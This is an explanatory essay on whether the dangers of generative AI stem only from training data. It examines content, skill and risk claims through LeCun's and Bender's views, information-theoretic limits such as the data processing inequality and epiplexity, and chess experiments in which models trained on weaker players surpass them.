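# Do the dangers of generative AI come only from its training data?

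## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

A generative model is a computer program that learns patterns from many examples and then produces text, images, computer code or molecular sequences. The best-known kind is the chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, which is built on a large language model (LLM) that learned mostly from text. Researchers and governments worry that someone could use a generative model to do serious harm, such as building a weapon or breaking into computers. A common reply is that a model can only repeat or rearrange what it learned from, so any danger was already in the data. On this view, people who worry about the danger should focus on the data rather than on AI safety, the study of how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it.

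That reply combines several claims that can be true or false independently, and most of the people cited to support it accept only part of it. To separate the claims, readers need to know roughly how a model is made.

### How developers make a generative model

The largest stage of training is pretraining. Developers gather an enormous body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. It predicts the next token throughout the text, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Given "she beat the eggs and folded in the", a trained model puts a high probability on "flour", a lower one on "sugar" and almost none on "carburettor". To write, it picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and predicts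 again. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) listed GPT-3, a leading model of the time, at 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes of training text. Models of proteins or images learn from sequences or pictures in a broadly similar way.

The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often answers written by experts. Its known weakness is that the examples can't cover everything. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, points out that people can ask endless questions. Experts cover the common ones, but many rare ones remain, and on those a model that seemed brilliant a moment earlier may produce nonsense. People who think models only echo their examples can cite this as support.

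In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and the training software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Sometimes people do the scoring. If the output is a program or a mathematical proof, a computer can score it by running or checking it, so nobody needs to read it.

This last arrangement makes the phrase "training data" ambiguous. In pretraining and fine-tuning, people mostly wrote the text that the model learns to produce. With an automatic checker, people supply the problem and the checker, and the model writes the attempts, so a successful attempt may be a solution that no person ever wrote down. Such an attempt counts as data in the broad sense of the term, which covers everything a model learns from before its release. But in that sense the objection is almost impossible to refute, since whatever a model learned in training was by definition in its training. It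 also stops being useful, because no one could have found the dangerous item by searching the data beforehand. In the narrow sense, training data is the text, code, images or sequences of pretraining, which someone could in principle inspect before training starts. The objection is only useful in practice in the narrow sense, so the term has that sense from here on unless otherwise noted. Two people can agree on every fact about how a model acquired a skill and still disagree about whether the skill came "from the data", because only one of them counts the reinforcement-learning tasks.

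A model can also use information that wasn't in its training data. It reads the prompt, which is whatever the user types or pastes in, and many products let it search the web or run tools such as a calculator. If a cook pastes in her grandmother's unpublished recipe and asks for quantities for forty guests, she gets back text that was in no training set. A defender of the objection can fairly answer that the new material came from the grandmother and the model only did the arithmetic. But that answer helps less than it seems to in judging danger, because a person with bad intentions uses the whole system, including search and tools.

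### Three claims inside one objection

The content claim is that a model's outputs contain nothing that was not already in its training data. The skill claim is that a model cannot outperform the best of the people or sources it learned from. The risk claim is that a model therefore adds no danger beyond that of its data, so the remedy lies with the data and not with AI safety. The risk claim does not follow from the other two, although "therefore" suggests that it does. Chess is a counterexample, if cheating in a tournament stands in for danger.

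Suppose a model has learned from a large archive of recorded games. For one endgame, the archive contains every position together with the right reply, though no single player ever found all the replies. If the model always reproduces the right reply, it outputs nothing that the archive lacks, so the content claim is true. But it plays the endgame better than anyone in the archive, so the skill claim is false. The risk claim is also false, because a cheat with the model on a hidden phone gets help that he could never get by smuggling in the archive and searching through it.

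Most games soon reach a position that nobody has had before, so a game played by a mediocre model is usually not in any archive, and the content claim fails. The model handles the new positions worse than the masters it learned from, as the skill claim predicts. But it is still much stronger than a beginner, so a beginner can cheat with it.

Finally, imagine a model that invents new openings and beats every master whose games it studied. Its owner uses it only to review his own games at home. The content claim and the skill claim are both false of this model, but the risk claim is true because there is no tournament for it to disrupt.

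Danger depends on who is using a model and what that person could have done without it, and neither the content claim nor the skill claim mentions users. The example also shows that the content claim is imprecise, because whether something counts as new depends on the size of the pieces being compared. Almost every chess game is new as a whole, even though almost all of its moves have been played before. Anyone who asserts the content claim should therefore say how large the pieces are, but hardly anyone does.

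### Who holds which claim

People most often illustrate the content claim with the "stochastic parrot", an image Bender and colleagues introduced at a conference in March 2021. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed", guided by probabilities and without reference to meaning. They argued from linguistics that a language pairs forms with meanings and that training text contains only the forms. A model that learned from text alone therefore has no access to the meanings, they reasoned, and readers supply the coherence they think they see. As evidence, they cited experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from comprehension tests and showed that models had been relying on them.

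This argument is about understanding and differs from the content claim, since stitching old forms together can yield sequences that nobody has written. When they made the argument, Bender and colleagues defined language models as systems trained on string prediction. Some models have since also been trained by practising against a proof checker, which their paper did not discuss.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes the opposite view of risk from the people who now borrow its metaphor. It does trace much of the harm to data, because text from the web overrepresents some groups and their prejudices, and it urges developers to choose data with care and collect only as much as they can document. But it also predicts that models will "reproduce and even amplify the biases in their input", and it warns of deliberate misuse. It cites McGuffie and Newhouse, who showed that GPT-3 could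 write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist. An extremist group could fill a message board with such text to make each new recruit feel surrounded by like-minded people. The opinions might all be old, but the ability to fake a crowd so easily would be new. The paper adds that personal details already in the open can do further harm once a model makes them easier to find, a point that anticipates a long dispute about public information.

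LeCun is the most prominent person to have stated the content claim plainly. He did so in Big Technology Podcast's *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?* (19 March 2025), when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. The host asked why systems that had more or less memorised human knowledge had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. LeCun answered that language models produce answers that fit the statistics of their text, and that "in their purest form, they really are incapable of inventing new things". He said they had already been trained on between 10 and 100 trillion tokens, which he estimated was all of the public internet, and the result was a system with "gigantic memory and retrieval ability".

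The word "purest" narrows LeCun's claim considerably. He knew that developers were adding reasoning to their models, and he described one method, in which the model generates many candidate answers and a separate system picks the best. He thought this was an inefficient add-on. In the conversation with Manyika, he says that models that search in this way "are no longer pure LLMs". This usage is defensible, but it means that an invention by a model with search attached would not count against his claim, which then covers less and less of what people actually use.

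For a while, events seemed to support LeCun. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there meant only that he knew of no solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, and that LeCun joined in mocking the announcement. OpenAI staff had mistaken the retrieval of known solutions for the discovery of new ones.

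Thirteen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with the model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step, and it passed several checkers run by independent mathematicians. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied, in remarks reprinted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), that no car yet drives itself under all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes near what an eight-year-old can do without being taught.

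That complaint differs from the one of March 2025 because it concerns the physical world rather than mathematical invention. He had been moving toward this view for some time. At VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, in 2026 he called language models superhuman at translation and some coding, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, which contradicts the skill claim in those fields. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that in Seoul on 12 October he said predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. Quoting his 2025 sentence without these other statements would misrepresent his present view.

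LeCun has given two separate arguments for a low estimate of risk. One, made at VivaTech, compares language models to the printing press. French Tech Journal paraphrases him as saying that they spread knowledge but do not generate it, and quotes him calling anyone who would block them as dangerous "a medieval obscurantist". This moves from the content claim to something close to the risk claim. The comparison is a strange choice for that purpose, because he credits the press, which generated no knowledge, with bringing mass literacy, the Enlightenment and the end of feudalism. It is a decent argument that the benefits of spreading knowledge outweigh the harms, but it doesn't show that spreading knowledge changes nothing.

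LeCun made a different argument at Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026. He doubted that language models could endanger humanity at all because they are "très limités dans leurs capacités" (very limited in their abilities), as quoted in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). His interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, followed two weeks later. The Sciences Po argument does not need the content claim. It rests on the models' limited abilities, so it would weaken if they turned out to be more capable. It is also about extinction, which is much harder to cause than a poisoning or a break-in.

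Other sceptics still hold a narrower content claim that leaves room for a good deal of discovery. 冷眸 (2026), in *把爱因斯坦的知识喂给大模型，它能发明相对论吗？*, translates and summarises "LLMs can't jump", a position paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind. Zahavy accepts that models are good at induction, drawing patterns from data, and at deduction, deriving theorems from given axioms. But he denies that they are capable of abduction, the leap to a new axiom that would explain something puzzling. He uses Einstein as his example. Newton's theory of gravity had no significant error in its predictions when Einstein set out to replace it, so a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to guide it towards general relativity. Einstein got there by imagining what a person in a falling lift would feel, and a model trained only on text has no such experience.

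In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, written in September 2026, the sociologist of science Harry Collins holds that frontier science needs a community able to coin language for problems no one foresaw. But he thinks that inside a closed space, with fixed rules or clean data, computers can discover things that humans have not discovered and even things that humans cannot, and he cites chess, Go and protein folding. So he rejects the skill claim outright for such spaces. That concession matters a great deal for the question of danger, because computer code is about as closed as a space can be.

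A short article by David Heslop and Joel Keep, two researchers in bioterrorism and health intelligence, comes closest to making the whole objection. In *Chatbots won't help anyone make weapons of mass destruction*, they write that chatbots are "based on already-existing data" and "unlikely to come up with anything genuinely new". They say a chatbot might give terrorists some ideas and a first direction, but little more. They wrote the article for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, no later than 7 December 2024, when Stuff (2024) carried it. Some citations use the later copy in The Decoder (2025), which makes the article look more recent than it is.

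Their title goes on to warn that other AI systems might help, but people who quote the article tend to leave this half out. Heslop and Keep are more concerned about tools for the life sciences, such as the AlphaFold series, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Yet AlphaFold also learned from existing data, in its case protein structures that biologists had already worked out. If relying on existing data doesn't make AlphaFold safe, it can't be what makes chatbots safe. By Heslop and Keep's own account, the two differ in what they can do. Heslop and Keep are also more open about their uncertainty than those who cite them. They write that "we simply do not know" whether new AI systems make a real difference to an untrained person seeking a pathogen.

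### Two ways to predict danger

In September 2024 OpenAI rated its new model o1 a "medium" risk for helping someone create a biological weapon, based on what the model could help a person do. The researchers Heslop and Keep replied partly on the same basis, arguing that o1 might help a novice navigate a public database of virus genetics faster, but that this would matter little. Their remark about already-existing data instead infers what models can contribute from what went into them.

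On the data-based account, the hazardous material in a model's training data best predicts its danger. Someone who holds this view would search the data for such material, grade what they found, and expect models with more hazardous data to be more dangerous. The natural remedy is data filtering, which removes chosen material before training. On the capability-based account, a model's capabilities best predict its danger, however it acquired them. Someone who holds this view would score the model on a set of tasks or measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. LeCun reasoned in this second way at Sciences Po and arrived at a low estimate of the danger.

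Supporters of the capability-based and data-based accounts disagree about which measurement to trust, but both assume that data shapes ability. Neither would expect a model trained only on chess games to help much with chemistry. Someone who holds the capability-based account may support data filtering as one way to reduce an ability, and someone who holds the data-based account may run tests as a precaution.

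Developers can inspect data before they spend money on training and before any dangerous ability exists, whereas they can test for abilities only after training. But inspectors have to recognise a hazard when they see it, in collections that Bender and colleagues already considered too large to document in 2021. Tests measure the abilities people fear, including any that come from reinforcement learning or tools. But testers find only what they think to look for. Bender and colleagues made the same complaint about bias audits, which work only if the auditor knows in advance which social groups to ask about.

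The two measurements will agree for most models, because a model trained on a lot of material about a subject is usually better at it. In those cases, it hardly matters which one a regulator prefers. The measurements disagree when a model whose training data looks clean does well on a hazardous task, or when a model trained on all the dangerous literature fails at it.

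## Does information theory stop a model from going beyond its data?

The best theoretical support for the content claim is the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another. The theorem correctly establishes an important limit, which is that processing data cannot add information about its source. But it treats every consequence of the data as already known, even those nobody has worked out.

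### What the theorem proves

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, measured information by the uncertainty it removes. Identifying the right combination for a lock with 1,024 equally likely combinations takes 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no questions that each halve the possibilities would leave only one. A note that the combination is even removes half the possibilities, so it carries 1 bit about the lock. The mutual information of X and Y, written I(X;Y), is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is zero if X and Y are unrelated.

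Let W be some fact about the world, D the training data and M the finished model. Suppose that W can affect M only through D. Training may involve chance, such as random starting values for the parameters, provided the chance has nothing to do with W. Then

I(W;M) ≤ I(W;D).

In words, the model cannot carry more information about the fact than the data did. The proof is short. There are two ways to add up what D and M together reveal about W, and they must give the same total:

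I(W;D) + I(W;M given D) = I(W;M) + I(W;D given M).

The last term on the left is zero, because anyone who already has the data learns nothing more about W from the model. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so removing both leaves the inequality. The same reasoning applies to the model's output, as long as the prompt adds no information about W.

*Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) puts the argument plainly: "you cannot know what has been forgotten before you heard about it." If the data show only that the combination is even, 9 bits are missing, and no amount of training will supply them.

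Other recent work uses the theorem to derive limits on performance. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) considers questions whose right answer depends partly on context that the model never receives. It proves that a model's answer cannot remove a larger share of the uncertainty about the right answer than the prompt does. If four answers are equally likely and the prompt eliminates two of them, no model's answer can remove more than half of the uncertainty.

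*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) applies the theorem to numerical data that lose information when someone puts them into language. It adds Fano's inequality, which converts the leftover uncertainty into a minimum error rate. This bound has no term for the model's size, the amount of training text or the computing power, so developers cannot get below it by scaling up. This is about the strongest theoretical case for the content claim.

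Even so, the theorem does not support the content claim as people usually state it. A model that picks 30 digits at random will almost certainly print a number nobody has ever written down. The theorem allows this because it limits only information about the world, and the random digits contain no such information.

### A consequence is not the same as an answer

The number 8051 is the product of two primes, 83 and 97, and of no other pair of primes. The product therefore determines the factors, so by Shannon's measure they add zero bits to it. But a person who has only the product still has to find them. Trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions. A quicker way is to notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Shannon's measure gives the same value whichever method the person uses, and even if they never find the factors.

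RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on this gap. Anyone may know the product of two very large primes, but reading the messages in practice requires the primes themselves. In August 1977, *Scientific American* printed a 129-digit product and a message that RSA's inventors had encrypted with it. Together they determined the original message completely, but nobody could do the computation needed to read it until April 1994, when a project with about 600 volunteers and 1,600 machines finished factoring the product.

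This gap has recently become a practical worry. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current encryption. According to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026), the official statements did not name the algorithms or say that RSA was broken, and US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In *Digital security*, Mario Gongora of De Montfort University asks what would happen if AI found mathematical shortcuts that let ordinary computers defeat existing encryption. By Shannon's measure, a shortcut for factoring would add no information to what the published products of primes already reveal, but it could still expose bank transactions and medical records.

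Shannon's theory deals with random quantities, so one might suspect that it is simply the wrong tool for a fixed number like 8051. The main alternative, Kolmogorov complexity, applies to single objects. The complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million digits of π have a low complexity because a short program can print them. The counterpart of Shannon's result is

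K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where f is any computation, K(f) is the length of its program and c is a constant. Running time appears nowhere in this formula. A few lines of code can factor any number by trying every divisor, so the factors again cost almost nothing, even if the code would need longer than the age of the universe. Mathematics as a whole comes out looking trivial. As kothasuhas points out in a blog post, the classical measures find little structure in mathematical proofs. By Kolmogorov's measure a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was always nearly free, since a short program could try every possible proof in turn.

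Some sceptics about language models accept this limit on what the theorem can show. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that models trained only to imitate their own output will not improve themselves without limit. But they refuse to rest that argument on the data processing inequality alone. They describe a row of n positions with a single mark at a random place. The row fixes the location of the mark completely, yet a learner with time to inspect only b positions gains on average

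log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b) bits.

With 1,024 positions, a learner who inspects half of them gains 5.5 of the 10 bits. A learner who inspects more of the same row gains more. Zenil and colleagues conclude that two learners under the same information bound can still differ greatly in what they find, so the bound alone doesn't settle the discussion.

They also note that a learner can make progress either by computing more from the evidence it has or by getting new evidence through observation or intervention. So a model may fail to answer because it lacks a fact or because it lacks computation, and the theorem rules out only inventing the missing fact. The same distinction arises in science. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) observes that running a simulation makes structure that was only implicit in a theory usable by people and programs.

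### Measuring what a limited observer can learn

The classical measures ignore how much computation it takes to use information, and the obvious fix is to account for it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) took an early step by proving that the data processing inequality fails if information means what a learner with limited data can use. Its example was BERT, an early language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. By the classical measures, the numbers contain no more information than the sentence, but they are much more useful to other programs.

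Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, went further. They started from three statements that classical theory supports and that practice seems to contradict:

- A fixed calculation cannot increase information, yet developers improve models with text that other models generated.
- The order of the data does not affect how much information they contain, yet language models predict English better forwards than backwards.
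- A model trained to predict its data can at best match the process that produced them, yet such a model can learn methods which that process never used.

Their replacement for the classical measures asks how briefly an observer with a limited amount of computing could describe the data. Consider every program P that runs within the limit and assigns a probability to each possible dataset. To describe the data X with the help of P, one needs the program itself plus enough extra bits to correct its predictions. The expected total is

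|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E means the average over possible data. The best program is the one that makes this total smallest. Its length is the epiplexity of the data, a name shortened from "epistemic complexity", and it measures the structure that this observer can learn. The extra bits are the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the observer.

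Random digits have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. A string such as 010101 has very little of either. A secure pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. The long string's Shannon entropy is only the length of the seed, but Finzi and colleagues prove that nearly every bit of the string looks random to any observer with realistic computing power. For such an observer, a fixed calculation has increased the information, though in this case the increase is pure noise.

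Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. During training, the loss is the number of bits needed to correct the model's prediction of each token. The simple estimate adds up how far each token's loss exceeds the final model's loss on that token, which is the area under the loss curve above its final level. Suppose the loss on five successive tokens is 8, 5, 4, 3 and 3 bits, and the final model's loss would be 3 bits on each. The excess is 5 + 2 + 1, so the model absorbed about 8 bits of structure. On pure noise the loss never falls, and on a trivial pattern it falls almost at once, so both give a small area, while a long, steady fall gives a large one.

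This estimate is a heuristic. A more rigorous version trains a "student" model on samples from a "teacher" and adds up how far their predictions differ at each step, but it typically takes 2 to 10 times as long. The simple estimate was usually several times higher, though the two ranked similar datasets similarly. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that both methods, as they stand, require too much computation to steer a model batch by batch during training.

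Finzi and colleagues first experimented with cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, each a tiny program. The researchers trained models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models learned the pattern almost immediately. Under rule 30, they made no progress, because the output was indistinguishable from noise for them. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power, and epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally short and take about the same amount of computation to run, so a program's size does not indicate how much there is to learn from its output.

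The order of the data also affected what the models learned. The researchers trained some models on chess games with the moves first and the final position last, and others on the same games with the final position first. Working out the moves from the final position is harder, and the models that had to do this had a higher loss but learned more structure. After fine-tuning, they were clearly better at judging which side had the better position, and about equally good at chess puzzles. Someone inspecting the two datasets would have found the same games in both.

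### Learning a method that the source never used

The third statement bears most directly on the content claim. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A model that can predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective story must have worked out who did it from the clues. The novelist may never have done that, since novelists can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues. Predicting the text can therefore require a skill that the novelist didn't need to write it.

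They tested this idea, which they call induction, by hiding part of the input. In one experiment, they took a random row of 32 cells, ran rule 30 for four steps and had the model predict the result with up to five of the starting cells hidden. The program that made the data only ran the rule forwards, but the model had to infer the hidden cells from the first part of the result to predict the rest. The computing power it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as one would expect if it was testing every possible combination. The model learned to work out everything that followed from the hidden cells, but its loss settled at exactly one bit per hidden cell because their values were random and couldn't be predicted in advance.

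An easier version used random sequences of eight symbols, in which the probability of each next symbol depended on the current one. The program that generated the sequences had the whole table of these probabilities and never estimated anything, but the model received only part of the table, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols. To predict well, the model had to use the entries it was given and estimate the missing ones from the sequence. Its final loss matched the theoretical best for a model that does both. Epiplexity was higher when some entries were missing than when all or none were.

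The other set of experiments concerned emergence, in which simple rules produce complicated patterns. Under rule 54, small shapes travel along the row and collide. A model with enough computing power can simulate every step with a short program, but a model with less has to learn the shapes and what happens when they meet. Finzi and colleagues compared models that directly predicted the row after 64 steps with models that wrote out 16 stages on the way. At low levels of computing power, the direct models did better, and their epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Past a threshold, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had found the short simulation. The researchers expect such drops to be rare with natural data, where the short program, if there is one, is out of reach.

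A defender of the content claim can correctly reply that all these methods were implicit in the data, just as the factors of 8051 are implicit in the number. But if "in the data" includes everything that follows from the data, the claim no longer limits what a model might work out. A better objection is that the tests used small models and artificial data. The theory is also less complete than the experiments. Finzi and colleagues think it likely, but have not proved, that the program needed to predict data can be arbitrarily larger than the program that generated the data. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, they do prove that data with unlimited epiplexity exist, but the proof guarantees only very slow growth.

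They also say that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular new task. It measures how much structure a model absorbs, regardless of what that structure is about. In their measurements, ordinary web text had more epiplexity than chess games, which had more than small photographs. Over 99% of the information in the photographs was effectively random. Text's higher epiplexity may help explain why training on it carries over to so many other tasks. But an inspector could not use epiplexity to tell whether a dataset would teach a model something dangerous.

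### What a model still cannot know

Suppose a bank sets the lock with 1,024 combinations at random and never writes the number down. The training data contain no information about the combination, so I(W;D) is zero and I(W;M) must be zero too. A model has a one in 1,024 chance of guessing it, however large the model is and however long it computes. This part of the content claim is correct, and it applies to any contingent fact, meaning one that could have been otherwise, as long as the data contain no trace of it.

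"No trace" is a demanding condition, though. People use birthdays and pets' names as passwords, so data about people carry some information about their passwords. Many websites also store each password as a hash, a scrambled version that is hard to reverse. If a hash leaks into the training data, it may be enough to determine the password, in which case the model lacks only the computation needed to recover it.

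The same distinction applies to more serious matters. A program's source code largely determines its behavior, so a flaw in published code is usually a consequence that nobody has worked out. A new drug's effect on a patient may also follow, in principle, from the laws of physics, but the calculation would be so large that in practice the effect is a missing fact until someone runs the trial.

The inequality also depends on the assumption that the world reaches the model only through its training data. That assumption fails as soon as the model can act. If it can try combinations on the lock, each attempt tells it something, and the formula for the marked row applies again: 512 attempts yield an average of 5.5 bits and an even chance of opening the lock. A web search can likewise supply a fact published after training, and an experiment can supply one that nobody knew. If E stands for everything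 the model gathers in these ways, the correct bound is

I(W;M) ≤ I(W;D,E).

Feedback can help even when it brings in no outside facts. A proof checker's verdict follows from the axioms, and the result of a chess game follows from the rules, but a model can use either to tell its good attempts from its bad ones. AlphaZero learned chess this way, by playing against itself.

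## How can a model that imitates people outperform them?

AlphaZero had no human games to copy, so it is not a fair test of the skill claim. A fairer test is a model that learns only by predicting what people did. In one precisely defined setting, such a model provably cannot outperform the best of those people, but a small change in how it picks its answers removes this limit.

### What an exact imitator can do

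Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, began the formal study of this question. They consider several experts who answer questions and a model that learns from the answers. Transcendence happens when the model's average score R on a test is higher than the best expert's:

R(model) > max R(expert).

They give the model every advantage, including unlimited data. A randomly chosen expert answers each question, with all experts equally likely, so the best possible prediction is the average of the experts' answer probabilities. If one chess player finds the right move in a position 50% of the time and another finds it 30% of the time, an exact imitator of the pair finds it 40% of the time. Its score on a whole test is likewise the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score. So the skill claim is true of an exact imitator in this setting.

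### Temperature and the majority vote

Nobody has to use a model as an exact imitator. Software can adjust the model's probabilities before it picks an answer, and the usual control is the temperature, written τ. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ).

At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest answer, and near zero the model always gives it.

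Suppose that every player in an archive chooses the right move with probability 0.4 and each of three wrong moves with probability 0.2. At temperature 0.5, the software squares these probabilities, giving 0.16 for the right move and 0.04 for each wrong one, and then divides by their sum, 0.28. This raises the probability of the right move to about 57%. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always chooses the right move, although every player it learned from chooses a wrong one 60% of the time.

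Low temperature works like a vote among the players, in which the most popular move wins even without a majority. This fails when many players make the same mistake. Suppose instead that the players choose the right move with probability 0.3, one tempting wrong move with probability 0.5 and two other wrong moves with probability 0.1 each. Lowering the temperature then makes the model choose the right move less often, and near zero it almost always chooses the tempting wrong one.

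| Temperature | Chance of the right move, scattered mistakes | Chance of the right move, one shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact imitation) | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 11% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Bender and colleagues predicted in 2021 that models would amplify the biases in their input. The last column shows a simple way this can happen, in which the model always makes an error that half of its sources make.

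Zhang and colleagues prove that a model beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if, and only if, it would also do so by always giving its likeliest answer. They also prove that low temperatures beat the best expert in two cases. In the first, a single expert knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random. In the second, several specialists each know one area and guess elsewhere. For example, suppose one player always finds the right move in openings and guesses among four moves in endgames, and another does the reverse. Averaged over the two players, the right move in any position has a probability of (1 + 0.25)/2, or 62.5%, and each of the three wrong moves has 12.5%. On a test with equal numbers of openings and endgames, each player scores 62.5%, while a model that imitates both scores 100% near zero temperature.

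### The chess experiment

To see whether this happens in practice, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess website. Each model was given games as plain text and trained to predict the next character, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

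At a temperature near zero, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500. That put the first model about 500 points above the best player in its data, and by the usual rating formula, a player with that advantage can expect to score about 95% of the available game points. At a temperature of 1, neither model beat the rating cap on its training data, as the theorem predicts. The gain at low temperature came mainly from a small share of positions, probably because weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and different players blunder differently.

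The third model did not surpass its cap of 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. As evidence, they found that players' moves in common positions varied less under the higher caps. They could compare only openings, early middlegames and endgames, since most other positions occur just once. A model this small may also be unable to play much above 1500 whatever it learns from, and we can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right.

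Either way, the skill claim is false for the first two models. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't. In the worked example above, players had already chosen the move that wins the vote, so the content claim still holds for single moves.

### Choosing between experts and combining them

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the voting effect skill denoising and describes two other ways a model can outperform its sources. One, skill selection, works because people tend to write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's, and each writes 80% of the text about their own field, with the other writing the rest. On a test divided evenly between the fields, each person scores 60%. A model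 that imitates this text exactly scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%.

The imitator beats both of them without any change of temperature. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which assumed that every expert was equally likely to answer every question. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that selection can work only if the average of

(rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b)

over the test questions is positive, where r is an expert's score on a question and g is that expert's share of the training text on it. In other words, the better expert on a subject must tend to write more about it. On a subject where the ignorant write most of the text, selection pulls the model towards their mistakes.

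To test these ideas, Abreu and colleagues replaced the people and places in a real database of facts with invented ones, so that no model could have seen the answers in its earlier training data. They simulated experts who each believed some true facts and some false ones, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, it did about as well as a single expert. In the selection experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts who wrote mostly about what they knew, the model answered almost all the questions correctly.

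The remaining kind, skill generalisation, concerns questions that no single expert can answer. For example, one expert may know who directed a film, while another knows where that director was born. For this harder test, the researchers used a model with a billion parameters. It learned the single facts almost perfectly and was also trained on 80,000 two-step questions that one expert could answer alone. On questions that required two experts' knowledge, it scored 34%, while simple guessing shortcuts scored 20%. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the score to 37%. Having the model write out the connecting fact first, a technique called chain of thought, raised it to over 60%. Once the model has written down the director's name, a single expert could answer the rest of the question.

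This model answered some questions that none of its sources could, but without written steps it failed on about two-thirds of such questions despite knowing nearly all the facts. Abreu and colleagues also leave out what they call skill discovery.

A model need not inherit the mistakes in its training text either. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), researchers improved models' reasoning by training them on worked solutions that all ended in a wrong answer. Sometimes this worked better than training on human-written solutions. The experiment shows that models can learn from solutions with wrong answers, perhaps because many of the steps before the mistake are sound. It doesn't show that a model can outperform the one it learns from, because the flawed solutions came from more capable models.

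### Failures away from the training data

The sceptics' best evidence comes from problems outside the training distribution, the range and mix of problems covered in training. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch so the researchers knew exactly what was in each one's training data. The models learned two operations on strings of letters. One shifts every letter 13 places through the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA.

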